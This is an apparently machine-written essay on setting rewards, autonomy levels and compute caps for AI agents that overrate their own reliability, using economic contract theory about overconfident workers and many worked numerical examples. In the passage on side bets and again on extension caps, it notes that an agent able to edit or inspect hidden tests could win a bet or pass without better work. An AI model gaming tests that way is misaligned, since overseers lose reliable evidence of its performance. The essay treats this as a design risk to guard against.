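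Take an agent that always believes *q* = *p* + 0.15. The developer wants it to move from A to B at *p* = 0.6 and from B to C at *p* = 0.8. The agent's beliefs at those points are 0.75 and 0.95, so its rewards have to make it switch there. If A pays nothing, these rewards do it:

- Reward for B = 4(*q* − 0.75) = 4*q* − 3
- Reward for C = reward for B + 20(*q* − 0.95) = 24*q* − 22

The multipliers 4 and 20 could be any positive numbers, since they change the size of the rewards but not the switching points. Setting *q* to 1 gives the payment for success, which is +1 for B and +2 for C. Setting *q* to 0 gives the payment for failure, which is −3 for B and −22 for C. Under the developer's own payoffs, a failure at level C lost three times what a success gained. Under this menu, the agent loses eleven times what it would gain from a success at that level.

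| True *p* | Belief *q* | Reward expected from B | Reward expected from C | Choice | Value to developer | Value if the developer's payoffs were the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.2 | −5.2 | A | 0 | −0.5 (agent picks B) |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.4 | −1.6 | B | +1 | −2 (agent picks C) |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | +1 | +2 | C | +4 | +4 (agent picks C) |

The agent still believes it will succeed 85% of the time when the real figure is 70%, but it now asks for review.

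Risk aversion would move the switching points. If an agent weighs losses one and a half times as heavily as gains, it treats B as +1 and −4.5, and chooses it only if it believes its chance of success is at least 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. An agent with *p* = 0.65 believes its chance is 0.80 and would leave the work to a person, although B is better. The developer doesn't need to separate the effects of overconfidence and caution. It can offer the agent several sets of stakes on tasks with known success rates, see where the agent switches, and set the rewards from that.

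### Where the correction stops working

A probability can't exceed 1, so a large enough overestimate makes an agent certain it will succeed. If the bias is 0.25, every agent whose true success probability *p* is at least 0.75 believes it can't fail. Agents with *p* = 0.76 and *p* = 0.95 therefore make the same choice from any menu. Raising the penalty for failure doesn't separate them, because both think they have no chance of incurring it.

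The developer has to give all these agents the same level. Level C is worth 30*p* − 24 more than level B, so C is the better choice if their average *p* is above 0.8. If they are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, the average is 0.875, and C is worth 5 per task against 2.75 for B. The developer then loses only about 0.15 per task by being unable to pick out the agents below 0.8. The loss is larger if many of the agents are just below 0.8, or if failures do more damage than in this example.

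If an agent overestimates its reliability by a constant amount, rewards can enforce a threshold only when the threshold plus the overestimate is below 1. Rewards therefore can't enforce the threshold for level C once the overestimate reaches about 0.2, or the threshold for level B once it reaches 0.4. If the overestimates measured on SWE-bench Pro before the work began were constant across tasks, rewards could separate A from B for GPT-5.2-Codex (35 points) and Claude Opus 4.5 (37 points), but not B from C. For Gemini 3 Pro (77 points), they couldn't separate any of the levels.

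Agents may be wrong in other ways. Suppose an agent thinks failure is only a quarter as likely as it is. It then believes its chance of success is 0.9 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.95 at *p* = 0.8, and it is certain of success only when success is certain. Rewards of +1 for success and −9 for failure at B, and +2 and −28 at C, would sort every such agent correctly, but the two thresholds in believed reliability are only 5 percentage points apart. An agent that switched as gradually as Qwen 80B would often choose the wrong level.

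Both calculations assume that agents with the same *p* have the same self-estimate. The weak ranking ability of current coding agents suggests that this is far from true, and knowing the average gap doesn't correct for the differences.

### How employers profit from overconfident workers

The economic literature on this problem mostly concerns employers, who pay in money. *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard* (De la Rosa, 2007) models an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries, and so makes pay depend on whether the project succeeds. The worker dislikes risk and the employer doesn't mind it. They know they disagree about the chance of success, and neither changes their mind. As in the corrected menu, the model calculates the employer's profit from the employer's probabilities and the worker's constraints from the worker's beliefs.

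The worker can be wrong about the basic chance of success, whatever the effort, or about how much effort adds to it. Write *v̂* for the amount that the worker thinks effort adds, and *c* for what the effort costs the worker. The worker makes the effort only if

*v̂* × (utility of pay after success − utility of pay after failure) ≥ *c*

If effort really raises the chance of success by 0.20 and lowers the worker's utility by 1, a worker with accurate beliefs needs a utility difference of 5 between success and failure to make the effort. A worker who thinks effort adds 0.25 needs a difference of only 4. De la Rosa calls this the incentive effect. The employer can offer a smaller bonus, so the worker bears less risk.

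The basic chance of success doesn't appear in that condition, but it matters because of what de la Rosa calls the wager effect, in which the worker effectively bets on the project against an employer with a better estimate. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the worker believes it is 0.85. A $10 bonus costs the employer $7 on average, but the worker values it at $8.50, ignoring risk aversion. The employer can therefore offer the bonus in exchange for a salary cut of nearly $8.50 and gain almost $1.50 on average.

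If the worker is only slightly overconfident, the incentive effect dominates. When the overconfidence is more serious, the wager effect dominates, and the employer offers a larger bonus than it needs to get the effort. This happens once the worker's estimate of the odds of success, multiplied by the ratio of the value of an extra dollar to the worker after success to its value after failure, exceeds the employer's estimate of those odds. In the example, the odds are 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 for the worker and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the employer, so the worker's are 2.43 times as high. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to pay, the employer raises pay after success to 2.43 times pay after failure, unless getting the effort takes a higher ratio.

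When employers compete, a worker who slightly overrates the value of effort gets a safer contract and is better off, but a seriously overconfident worker bears too much risk and is worse off. A single employer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps the gains instead.

De la Rosa's model doesn't allow the worker to be certain of success. If it did, the employer could attach an unlimited punishment to failure, and the worker would accept, expecting never to face it. The agents with a 25-point overestimate are in the same situation. An employer who only wants effort could exploit this, but a developer couldn't use penalties to sort these agents.

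Sinander (2024), in *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, gives general definitions of overconfidence and optimism based on the contracts people choose. Overconfident people overestimate their influence on the outcome, and optimistic people expect too good an outcome. The more confident of two people will choose a contract that depends on results over fixed pay whenever the less confident one would. The more optimistic of two people will choose the contract whose pay rises more steeply with results whenever the less optimistic one would.

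The measured gaps for AI agents combine overconfidence about how easy a task is with overconfidence about how much extra time helps. One agent might put its chance of success at 0.85 because it thinks the task is easy, and another because it thinks it can fix anything given enough time. Both would choose the same option from a menu of autonomy levels, but the second would ask for more compute.

### Pay when nobody can measure the result

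Much of agents' work, such as a research summary or a design document, has no definitive test of success. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (Foschi and Santos-Pinto, 2021) studies pay for human work of this kind. The firm and the worker each privately judge whether the work is acceptable, and both report their judgments. The firm's judgment is more accurate.

When the worker's beliefs are accurate, pay depends only on the firm's report. Suppose high effort costs the worker 10 more than low effort and raises the chance of a favourable report by 40 percentage points. The worker then needs 10/0.4 = 25 for a favourable report to choose high effort. If the worker thinks effort raises the chance by 50 points, 20 is enough, and the firm saves 5 on each favourable report.

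The firm would also save money by calling good work bad. The contract prevents this by making the firm lose money whenever it reports that the work was unacceptable and the worker reports that it was acceptable. The worker doesn't receive this money. If the worker agrees with 80% of the firm's favourable opinions, the loss must be 25/0.8, or 31.25.

The result changes if workers greatly overrate the accuracy of their own opinion. The firm then does best to base pay partly on the worker's self-assessment, and to pay most when both reports are favourable. The worker overestimates how often the reports will agree, and so overvalues this offer. A moderate bias of this kind can make both sides better off, but a large one makes the worker worse off. In this model, overestimating the chance of success never makes both better off.

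This gives a developer little reason to make an AI agent's reward depend on its self-assessment. In the model, the worker's opinion adds no information to the firm's, and the firm uses it only because the worker overvalues it. A developer asks for an agent's opinion because the agent may know something the developer doesn't. The developer also saves nothing by calling good work bad, so it doesn't need a costly penalty to keep itself honest.

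### A laboratory test of the wage predictions

Sautmann (2011), in *Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs*, tested the wage predictions on 92 people, mostly undergraduates, who took a ten-question trivia quiz and guessed their scores. The quarter who overestimated most and the quarter who underestimated most became workers in two separate groups, and everyone else became an employer. Overconfident workers guessed 1.4 points too high on average, and underconfident workers guessed 2.3 points too low.

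In each round, an employer offered one wage for a high result and another for a low one. The worker could refuse and collect 100 points, or accept and decide whether to invest 20 points to raise the chance of a high result by 30 percentage points. The chance also rose with the worker's ability. In half the rounds, ability was the quiz score, and employers knew the true scores and guesses in their group but not which worker they had. In the control rounds, ability was a number the computer assigned, and everyone saw the group's numbers, so nobody was biased.

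Sautmann compared the two groups after subtracting their differences in the control rounds. Over the first eight rounds of each kind, an employer's expected profit per round was 23.7 points higher with an overconfident worker than with an underconfident one, a difference equal to 36% of the average profit in the control rounds. The overconfident worker's expected payoff was 19.3 points lower and the expected wage 20.6 points lower. Both groups were biased, and part of the difference comes from underconfident workers demanding higher pay, so the figures don't measure how much an employer gains over hiring someone with accurate beliefs.

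De la Rosa's wager effect implies that employers should also widen the difference between the two wages for very overconfident workers. Most didn't, and the difference barely changed (0.3 points). Employers paid overconfident workers less instead. The three most profitable employers in each group widened the difference by about 7 points on the same comparison, though the evidence for this is weak.

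From the workers' decisions, Sautmann estimated that the most profitable contract for overconfident workers paid 90 for a high result and nothing for a low one. A worker would have expected about 197 points from it and received about 122 on average. But the bias faded as workers saw their results. The overconfident workers' relative loss was 19.3 points in the early rounds and 12.5 over all rounds.

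### Why a developer doesn't profit in the same way

An employer can pay an overconfident worker less because the worker overvalues the wages. An AI agent's reward is a number in a prompt or a training signal, and a large reward costs the developer no more than a small one. The developer therefore saves nothing equivalent to the $1.50 that the employer kept in the example.

The agent doesn't share the loss from a failure either. A worker on a risky contract earns less when the project fails, which covers part of the employer's loss. In the worked example, the developer loses 30 if an agent at level C fails, no matter how many points the developer deducts from the agent's score.

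The incentive effect may still exist, since an agent that overrates the value of checking its work might check it for a smaller reward, but that saves nothing when rewards are free. An agent's overconfidence is mostly a disadvantage for a developer, though it may help to offset excessive caution. The wage results would apply again if another company supplied the agent and was paid by results. A supplier that overrated its agent would accept a lower price, and the buyer would gain, provided the contract made the supplier pay for failures.

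Training on the corrected menu's rewards can also teach an agent to choose the wrong option. An agent with *p* = 0.7 that rightly chooses B expects a reward of 0.4. Its actual average reward from B is 4 × 0.7 − 3 = −0.2, and it would get 0 by choosing A, so training will tend to teach it to choose A.

Sautmann's workers learned from their results within a few rounds, and an agent learns much more thoroughly in training. An agent that learned fully from the corrected rewards would switch levels at true success rates of 0.75 and 0.95 instead of the correct 0.6 and 0.8. At *p* = 0.9 it would ask for a review it didn't need, and the developer would get 3 per task instead of the 6 it would get from level C. The corrected rewards are therefore suitable only while the agent's beliefs stay fixed. A developer who trains the agent on the outcomes of its choices should use the original payoffs of +4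 and −6 for B and +10 and −30 for C, because an agent that learns from those will switch at 0.6 and 0.8.

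## Designing the menu when the overestimate is hidden

The corrected menu relied on every agent overestimating itself by the same 15 points. In practice the overestimate varies between agents and between tasks, so a developer can't tell from a single self-estimate how much to subtract. Suppose two agents both estimate that they will succeed 85% of the time, but the first is right and the second succeeds only 55% of the time. A developer who knew this would let the first act alone and give the second's work to a person. But no menu that rewards agents only for success or failure will make them choose differently.

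### Why X and Y choose alike

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent's reward depends only on the item it chose and on whether the task succeeded.
2. The agent judges each item by its self-estimate.
3. X and Y have the same self-estimate.
4. X and Y have the same preferences, including the same dislike of risk.

Suppose a menu item gives a reward of *s* for success and *f* for failure. An agent that estimates its own success probability as *q* values the item at *q* × *u*(*s*) + (1 − *q*) × *u*(*f*), where *u* measures how much the agent cares about a reward. This value doesn't depend on the true success probability *p*, so X and Y rank the items on any menu the same way. Their choices could differ only in how they break ties, which has no connection to ability.

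A developer might try to deter Y from choosing level C by raising the penalty for failure there. With the original payoffs, both agents value B at 2.5 and C at 4. Raising the penalty from 30 to 40 lowers the value of C to 2.5 for both X and Y, so any higher penalty makes both prefer B to C.

*Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) has the same structure. It models customers who sign a contract before they know whether their tastes will change. In one extension, each customer has a belief about the chance of a change, but neither the customer nor the seller observes the true chance. The conditions that determine customers' choices depend only on this belief, and the true chance enters only the seller's profit.

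The second premise holds fairly well for current models, since Barkan and colleagues could predict nearly all of their models' contract decisions from the models' stated estimates.

### What the hidden difference costs

Suppose that there are equal numbers of X and Y agents.

| Level | Value with X (*p* = 0.85) | Value with Y (*p* = 0.55) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a person does the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
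| B, the agent works and a person reviews | +2.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| C, the agent acts alone | +4 | −8 | −2 |
| The best level for each agent | +4 (C) | 0 (A) | +2 |

If both agents must have the same level, B is the best choice, and the developer loses 1 per task compared with knowing which agent is which. A menu corrected for a 15-point overestimate gives the same result, because X and Y overestimate themselves by 15 points on average. X then gets a review it doesn't need, and Y gets work that a person should do.

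The best common level depends on the mix. If a share *k* of the agents are X, the average success rate across all agents is 0.55 + 0.3*k*. When fewer than one in six agents are X, this average is below 0.6, and the developer should use level A for all of them. When more than five in six are X, it is above 0.8, and the developer should use level C. In between, level B is best, and the loss compared with full knowledge is 0.5 + *k* per task, which peaks at 1.33 when exactly five in six agents are X. At that share, the few Y agents are just enough to make level C no better than level B, so a developer with mostly reliable agents can lose more than one with an even mix.

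Only the average success rate matters, because the value of each level rises linearly with *p*. So the best a developer can do with this kind of menu is to group agents by self-estimate and give every agent in a group the level that suits the group's average.

### Rewarding something other than success

Dropping the first premise gives the developer more options. X and Y agree about their chance of finishing the task, but they may disagree about how the work will go. Suppose X expects its first version to pass a set of hidden tests 80% of the time, while Y expects its own to pass only 60% of the time but is confident that it can fix whatever breaks.

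The developer sets the ordinary rewards so that an agent with a self-estimate of 0.85 is indifferent between levels B and C. It then attaches a side bet to C that adds 3 to the reward if the first version passes the hidden tests and subtracts 7 if it doesn't. X values the bet at 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = +1 and Y at 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1, so X chooses C and Y chooses B.

This works even if the agents' beliefs about the first version are inaccurate, as long as those beliefs differ in a way that tracks true ability and the developer knows which way they differ. If the reliable agents were the less confident ones about first versions, the same bet would send Y to level C. An agent that is overconfident about everything would also expect its first version to pass 80% of the time, so the developer couldn't use the bet to distinguish it from X. Coding agents are weak at telling their good patches from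 their bad ones, which is a reason to expect such overconfidence, though no experiment has tried these bets on them.

A difference in preferences (the fourth premise) could also separate X and Y. If Y were more averse to losses than X, it would choose the safer level. But the more loss-averse agent could just as easily be the reliable one, and then the developer would review its work instead of the unreliable agent's.

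### Menus that sort people by optimism

In the economic literature on hidden beliefs, a contract that pays by results is a bet between two people who disagree about the odds. Eliaz and Spiegler (2005), in *Speculative Contracts*, give the example of an employer who lets a worker choose between a fixed wage and a share of the profits in order to find out how optimistic the worker is. With invented numbers, it works like this:

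1. The employer thinks a project has a 50% chance of success. One worker, a realist, agrees, while another, an optimist, puts the chance at 80%. Neither worker minds risk, and each will take the job if it seems to be worth at least $20.
2. The employer offers a choice between a fixed wage of $20 and a profit share that pays $26 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails.
3. The realist values the profit share at $13 and takes the fixed wage. The optimist values it at $20.80 and takes the share.
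4. The share costs the employer $13 on average, so the employer saves $7 on the optimist and learns which worker is which.

The menu separates the two workers because their beliefs differ. X and Y would both take the profit share.

The employer could also raise the stakes. Adding a $1 fine for failure and 25 cents to the payment for success leaves the optimist just as willing to sign, and earns the employer another 37.5 cents on average. By this arithmetic the bet could grow without limit, but *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) shows that a limit appears when one of the parties can change the outcome. In one example, two partners work on a project that is completed only if both make an effort, and they bet on whether it will be. Suppose one partner would lose 6 by shirking, net of the effort saved. If the bet pays that partner over 6 more when the project is unfinished than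 when it is finished, the partner will shirk. The project is then certain to fail, so the partners have nothing to bet on.

The side bet on the first version has the same weakness. The agent gets 10 more points if the tests pass than if they fail, so an agent that can edit the tests, or find out what they contain, can win the bet without writing better code. Side bets are suitable only for events that the agent can't easily influence.

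#### A casino's bet on its visitors

*Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* contains another two-type example, in which people bet on their own behaviour. A casino visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6. After that game, the visitor will be hooked and willing to pay up to $5 for each of ten more. Some visitors know this about themselves, and others are sure they will stop after one game.

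The casino offers a standard price of $6 per game and a promotion in which the first game is free and ten more cost $49.99 in total. Visitors who are sure they will stop after the free game take the promotion and end up paying $49.99. Visitors who know they will be hooked choose the standard price, because at $6 a game they won't want to continue and will play only once. Eliaz and Spiegler show that the casino would offer everyone the same contract if it agreed with each visitor about the chance of getting hooked.

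The casino doesn't need to know whether any particular confident visitor is wrong. Even if some of them really do stop after the free game and pay nothing, the promotion earns more than the $6 per visitor the casino makes at the standard price, as long as fewer than about 88% of the confident visitors are right. Like the developer with X and Y, the casino sees a group who share a belief, can't separate those who are right from those who are wrong, and chooses the terms by how the group behaves on average.

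### When confidence is evidence about ability

If the size of the overestimate is related to ability, a belief carries information about ability even when it is wrong. *Contracting with Type-dependent Naïveté* (Foschi, 2016) adds the assumption of such a relationship to the literature. In its model, an employer faces productive workers, who find effort easy, and unproductive workers, who find it hard. The workers don't yet know which kind they are. Optimists overrate their chance of being productive and pessimists underrate it, and the proportion of pessimists differs between productive and unproductive workers.

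In one of Foschi's illustrations, half of the workers are productive, while optimists put their own chance of being productive at two thirds and pessimists put theirs at one third. Suppose that 30% of the productive workers and 80% of the unproductive ones are optimists (these proportions are invented). A group of 100 workers then has 55 optimists, of whom 15 are productive, and 45 pessimists, of whom 35 are productive. An optimist therefore has a 27% chance of being productive and a pessimist has a 78% chance, so the employer should treat confidence as a bad sign. If optimists were equally common among productive and unproductive workers, the employer would learn nothing about a worker's productivity from the worker's belief.

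Foschi's main result is that, because of this inference, the employer faces a trade-off between designing contracts to profit from the most mistaken workers and designing them to get the efficient amount of effort from the most common kind of worker. Effort is efficient when the extra output from one more unit would exactly offset the extra burden on the worker.

A developer has little use for the first of these aims but can use the inference. Of the three models in the SWE-bench Pro experiment, Gemini 3 Pro gave the highest estimates before the work and solved the fewest tasks. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result shows why a developer shouldn't assume that a more confident agent deserves more autonomy.

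A menu can even give the more confident agents less autonomy. Suppose that agents which believe 0.8 really succeed 85% of the time and should have level C, while agents which believe 0.9 succeed 70% of the time and should have level B. These rewards sort them correctly:

| Item | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Value at a belief of 0.8 | Value at a belief of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level C | +1 | −3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
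| Level B | +4 | −20 | −0.8 | +1.6 |

The more confident agents take the item with the higher stakes, and the developer attaches a review to that item. This assumes that agents care only about the reward. An agent that also values acting alone may choose level C anyway.

#### Choosing again after the work has started

Workers in Foschi's model sign a contract based on a biased belief about their own productivity, then choose how hard to work after learning how productive they are. Two optimists who signed the same contract can therefore choose different levels of effort if one turns out to be more productive than the other. The employer designs each contract with both choices in mind.

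A developer could copy this by letting the agent choose between B and C near the end of a run rather than at the start. This helps only if the beliefs of X and Y diverge as they work. On SWE-bench Pro, the estimates for successful and failed runs barely diverged, so choosing later would have made almost no difference. On research questions, they did diverge once the agent had settled on a line of search, so a late choice looks worth trying there. The agent has already used the compute by then, but the developer can still decide whether a person should check the answer.

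Agents may also be reluctant to find out more before they choose. Downs (2020), in *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Overconfidence*, models a worker who can make an effort to learn whether a project will be cheap or expensive before carrying it out. A worker who is already nearly sure that it will be cheap has little reason to check, so the employer has to offer a stronger incentive. When the overconfidence is severe, no contract in the model gets the worker to check. A developer can simply make the agent run the check.

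### Overconfident workers who know they differ in productivity

Another part of Downs's dissertation comes closer to the X and Y problem, because the workers know something about their own ability that the employer doesn't. Some workers are more productive than others, and each knows which group they belong to, but all of them overestimate their productivity. The employer sees only output, which is the sum of effort and productivity, and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each unit of output.

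Suppose each unit of output is worth 10 to the employer and effort *e* costs the worker *e*²/2. The efficient effort is then 10, and a worker's effort equals the bonus per unit. A worker who overestimates their productivity by 2 units expects a bonus on 2 units they will never produce. A single employer that could see productivity would exploit this by raising the bonus to 12 and cutting the salary. The excess effort wastes 2 per worker. Downs's equations imply that the bonus always exceeds the efficient level by the size of the overestimate.

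When productivity is hidden, the more productive workers may pretend to be less productive to get the higher salary in the contract meant for the less productive workers. The employer discourages this by lowering the bonus in that contract. If half the workers are in each group, and their believed productivities are 5 and 7, the bonus falls from 12 to 10. The two distortions happen to cancel, so the less productive workers make the efficient effort. With other numbers, their effort could be above or below the efficient level.

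Competition between employers removes some of this benefit. Each firm has to offer the large-bonus contracts that overconfident workers like best, and it lowers the bonus for less productive workers only as much as it must to keep the groups choosing different contracts. Everyone's effort therefore stays too high. Downs concludes that a market with one employer can be more efficient than a competitive one, although workers are better off under competition.

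This sorting works because the less productive workers believe they are less productive. In the example, suppose their true productivity is 3 and the others' is 5, and both groups overestimate themselves by 2. If the less productive workers overestimated themselves by 4 instead, everyone would believe their productivity was 7, and no choice of salary and bonus could separate the two groups, as with X and Y. A menu can therefore sort overconfident agents of hidden ability as long as their beliefs about their own ability still differ.

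### Learning an agent's beliefs from repeated offers

The developer has made only one offer so far, but several would reveal more about the agent's beliefs, because each choice rules some of them out. Suppose an offer pays 1 − *t* for success and −*t* for failure. An agent that doesn't mind risk should accept only if it estimates its chance of success to be above *t*. If its estimate is 0.85, it accepts at *t* = 0.5 and 0.75, declines at 0.875, and accepts at 0.8125. After these four offers, the developer knows that the estimate is between about 0.81 and 0.875. After ten, it would know the estimate to within 0.001.

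Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, study a more general version, in which the agent works through several steps and has mistaken beliefs about what its actions will lead to. The principal (the party that offers the contracts) knows the true probabilities and has a list of beliefs that the agent might hold. In each round, the principal does the following:

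1. It picks a candidate belief at random, in proportion to how likely it currently thinks each one is.
2. It works out the cheapest payments that would get an agent with that belief to take the actions the principal wants.
3. It offers those payments and watches what the agent does.
4. It gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the agent's actions, and less to the others.

The principal learns about the agent's beliefs only from the agent's actions, because the results of those actions depend on the true probabilities, which the principal already knows.

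Yılmaz and colleagues tested this in small simulations with 5 states, 3 actions and 300 candidate beliefs, over 200 rounds. When the candidates included the agent's real belief and each round had three steps, the principal consistently identified it. With only one step per round, the principal sometimes kept some weight on wrong candidates, because they predicted the same actions as the real belief in the situations that came up. When the real belief wasn't among the candidates, the principal never settled on a single one, though it lost less when some candidates were close to the real belief. Even small errors about the agent's beliefs sometimes led to large losses. Yılmaz and colleagues give no proof that the method works in general, and their simulations assume that the agent always chooses the best action according to its own beliefs.

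The method would help with the problem in the previous section, where the developer knows how often an agent succeeds but not how far it overestimates itself. With X and Y, the developer has the reverse problem. After ten offers, it would know that both agents believe their success rate is 0.85, but not which one is right, because both would have accepted and declined the same offers. Repeated contracts also produce a record of successes and failures, which the developer can use to tell the two agents apart.

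The menu also has a practical problem, because an agent's choices can't reveal its beliefs if they don't change with the stakes. Wang and colleagues found that models answered almost every question regardless of the penalty stated in the prompt.

### Wages, refusal and AI agents

Much of this theory explains how an employer saves on wages, which a developer doesn't pay. Offering an AI agent a choice between a fixed wage and a profit share would only reveal how reliable it thinks it is, which the developer could learn more easily by asking, provided the agent answers honestly.

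The efficiency result in Downs's model also depends on money. The employer lowers the less productive workers' bonus because it would otherwise have to pay the more productive ones a premium to keep them from posing as less productive. If the premium cost nothing, the employer would have no reason to lower anyone's bonus.

The workers and customers in these models can also refuse to sign, so every contract has to look at least as good to them as refusing. An AI agent usually can't refuse, so the developer can assign X and Y to level B without making it attractive to them, and can order a check that an overconfident worker would need a bonus to perform. The developer therefore often doesn't need a menu. If the agent reports its self-estimate honestly, the developer can look up the success rate of agents that gave the same estimate and assign a level based on that rate.

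Agents with the same beliefs and preferences choose alike whether or not they earn wages or can refuse an offer. Foschi's inference from confidence to ability doesn't depend on wages or the right to refuse either, and requires only data on how confidence and ability are related. Learning beliefs from repeated offers doesn't require money in principle, but it does require an agent that responds to rewards.

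A company that supplies agents cares about money and can refuse a contract, so a buyer could use a menu to sort suppliers. The buyer could offer each one a choice between a flat fee and a higher fee with a refund for failed tasks. The suppliers that trust their agents most would take the refund contract, including any that trust them too much.

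## Usage tiers: how much time, compute and checking an agent may choose

An agent on an autonomy menu chooses once per task, and its permission determines whether an action may take effect. A usage tier instead limits how long the agent can work, and within that limit the agent decides after every step whether to continue. That decision should depend only on the resources the next step will use and what the step is likely to achieve, not on the resources already used.

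### When another block of work pays

Suppose a finished task is worth $10 and each block of work costs $1. Another block is worthwhile only if it has at least a 0.1 chance of finishing the task. An agent that estimates this chance at 0.2 expects to gain $10 × 0.2 − $1 = $1 per block. If the true chance is 0.05, it loses $0.50 per block on average. The agent expects to finish in about five blocks but will need 20 on average, so if it never gives up, it spends an average of $20 to earn $10.

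A sensible agent would treat each failure as a sign that the task is too hard. Suppose the agent has a 0.2 chance of success per block on 70% of tasks and no chance on the rest. The next block has a 0.109 chance of success after three failures and a 0.098 chance after four, so the agent should stop after four. An agent that overestimates the share of solvable tasks will continue longer, even if it learns correctly from every failure.

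| Share of tasks the agent thinks it can solve | Blocks before it gives up | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | 4 | +0.87 |
| 85% | 8 | +0.51 |
| 95% | 14 | −0.85 |

An overestimate of 15 points doubles the work on an impossible task, and one of 25 points more than triples it.

### Caps, extensions and rising charges

A fixed cap of four blocks gives the best average result here, whatever the agent believes. The developer needs data on past tasks to choose the number, and the cap will end some runs that are about to succeed.

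The developer could let the agent ask for an extension. After four failed blocks, 49% of the unfinished tasks are still solvable, but an agent that initially put its chance of success at 85% will ask for more time on all of them. Granting every request would be the same as having no cap. The agent's estimates during the work add little information, since on SWE-bench Pro they fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

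Evidence that the developer can verify is more useful. Suppose the number of passing tests has just risen on 80% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the impossible ones. Where it has risen, the next block has a 0.14 chance of success and is worth running. Where it hasn't, the chance is 0.04. As with the side bets, the agent must not be able to edit the tests.

A charge that rises with use is deducted from the agent's own score. Suppose each of the first four blocks takes 1 point and each later block takes 1.5. An agent that began 85% confident that the task was solvable expects to gain 1.4 points from the fifth block, so it stops after four. One that began 95% confident expects 1.8 points and gives up only after nine blocks. A charge above 2 points for later blocks would stop both after four, because even a task that is certainly solvable yields an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 points per block. An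 agent that had just found the bug, and put its chance of success in the next block at 0.9, would still continue.

This flexibility gives a charge an advantage over a cap only if agents respond to the stakes, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested mostly ignored a stated penalty. A cap with extensions for verifiable progress is safer.

### When overconfidence cuts checking short

Overconfidence prolongs unfinished work, but it can also make an agent stop too soon once it thinks the work is done. Suppose an undetected failure loses 30 units, as in the autonomy example, and a check uses 1 unit and would catch any error in time to avoid the loss. An agent that is 98% sure of its patch expects the check to save 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 units, so it skips the check. If such patches are right only 70% of the time, the check would have saved 9 units on average.

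The workers in Downs's model are also reluctant to check. A little overconfidence still raises the employer's profit, because the worker accepts lower pay. With more overconfidence, the incentive needed to make the worker check can grow faster than the saving on pay, and profit can fall. A developer pays its agent no wages, so when the agent doesn't check, the developer loses information and saves nothing on pay.

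Downs's worker is wrong about what a check will find. An agent can also be wrong about how much its checks prove, for example by being almost certain that a program works because it passed three tests. The SWE-bench Pro reviewers that trusted plausible but faulty patches may have made this kind of mistake.

#### Fixing the amount of checking in advance

*Imposing commitment to rein in overconfidence in learning* (Fernandez, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2024) models an agent that must guess which of two equally likely answers is right. The agent observes a noisy stream of evidence, pays *c* per unit of time, and earns 1 for a correct guess. It believes the evidence is η times as precise as it really is, and never corrects this belief. The principal also earns 1 for a correct guess but doesn't pay *c*.

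The principal offers one of two contracts. Under the flexible contract, the agent stops whenever it feels sure enough. Under the commitment contract, it chooses a duration beforehand and must keep to it. Overconfidence then has up to three effects:

- The cost effect: evidence that seems more precise seems better value, so the agent wants more of it.
- The oversaturation effect: the agent thinks it has already learned a lot, so it wants less.
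- The oversensitivity effect: the agent mistakes noise for strong evidence and stops sooner than it planned. This happens only under the flexible contract.

An agent that commits chooses the duration *T* at which

*f*′(η*T*) = *c*/η

where *f*(*t*) is the chance of guessing correctly after listening for time *t* to evidence whose precision the agent judges correctly, and *f*′ is how fast that chance is rising. The η on the right produces the cost effect, because it makes listening seem cheaper. The η on the left produces the oversaturation effect, because the agent thinks it has learned as much as it would in η*T*.

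Solving the model's equations for a listening cost of 0.1 gives these results:

| η | Agent's confidence when it stops, flexible | Correct guesses, flexible | Correct guesses, committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accurate) | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| 2 | 97% | 85% | 84% |
| 4 | 99% | 74% | 81% |

An accurate agent does better when it can react to what it hears. But Fernandez and colleagues prove that the principal should switch to commitment once overconfidence passes a threshold, just above 2 in this example.

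When listening is expensive, the principal may prefer an overconfident agent. At a listening cost of 1, a committed agent with η = 4 guesses correctly 63% of the time, compared with 62% for an accurate agent that is free to stop. But the principal gains only because the agent bears the cost of the extra listening. A developer pays for the compute itself, so it loses most of that advantage.

The principal in the model can't set the duration herself. Fernandez and colleagues note that if she could, she would choose the longest one the agent would accept. A developer can set it directly, by requiring a fixed list of checks before the agent may report that it has finished. A sensible exception is to let the agent stop checking when a check fails, since it then knows the work needs fixing. Letting it stop because the early checks passed would bring back the oversensitivity effect.

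The model assumes an agent that never learns how noisy its evidence is. Nobody appears to have directly measured how much AI agents overrate their own checks, so the level at which a developer should switch to a fixed list is unknown.

### Phone plans for people who misjudge their usage

Mobile phone companies also sell allowances to people who forecast badly. *Selling to Overconfident Consumers* (Grubb, 2009) studies customers who may forecast their average usage correctly but underestimate how much it varies. Companies often offer them a three-part tariff, which consists of a fixed fee, an allowance of units at no extra charge, and a charge for each unit beyond the allowance.

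Suppose a customer expects to use 300 minutes of calls every month but uses 100 in half of the months and 500 in the other half. One plan costs $45 a month for unlimited calls, and another costs $35 for 300 minutes plus 40 cents for each extra minute. The customer chooses the second plan, expecting to pay $35 a month. In busy months, the bill is $35 + 200 × $0.40 = $115, so the average is $75. The plan refunds nothing for the 200 unused minutes in quiet months, but a customer who doesn't expect quiet months wouldn't choose a plan for its refunds.

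Grubb shows that both monopolists and competing firms have an incentive to offer such tariffs. *Selling to Overconfident Consumers* uses records from a large American phone company to rule out the explanation that customers choose these tariffs because they forecast their usage accurately. Firms can sometimes be better off if customers lose their overconfidence.

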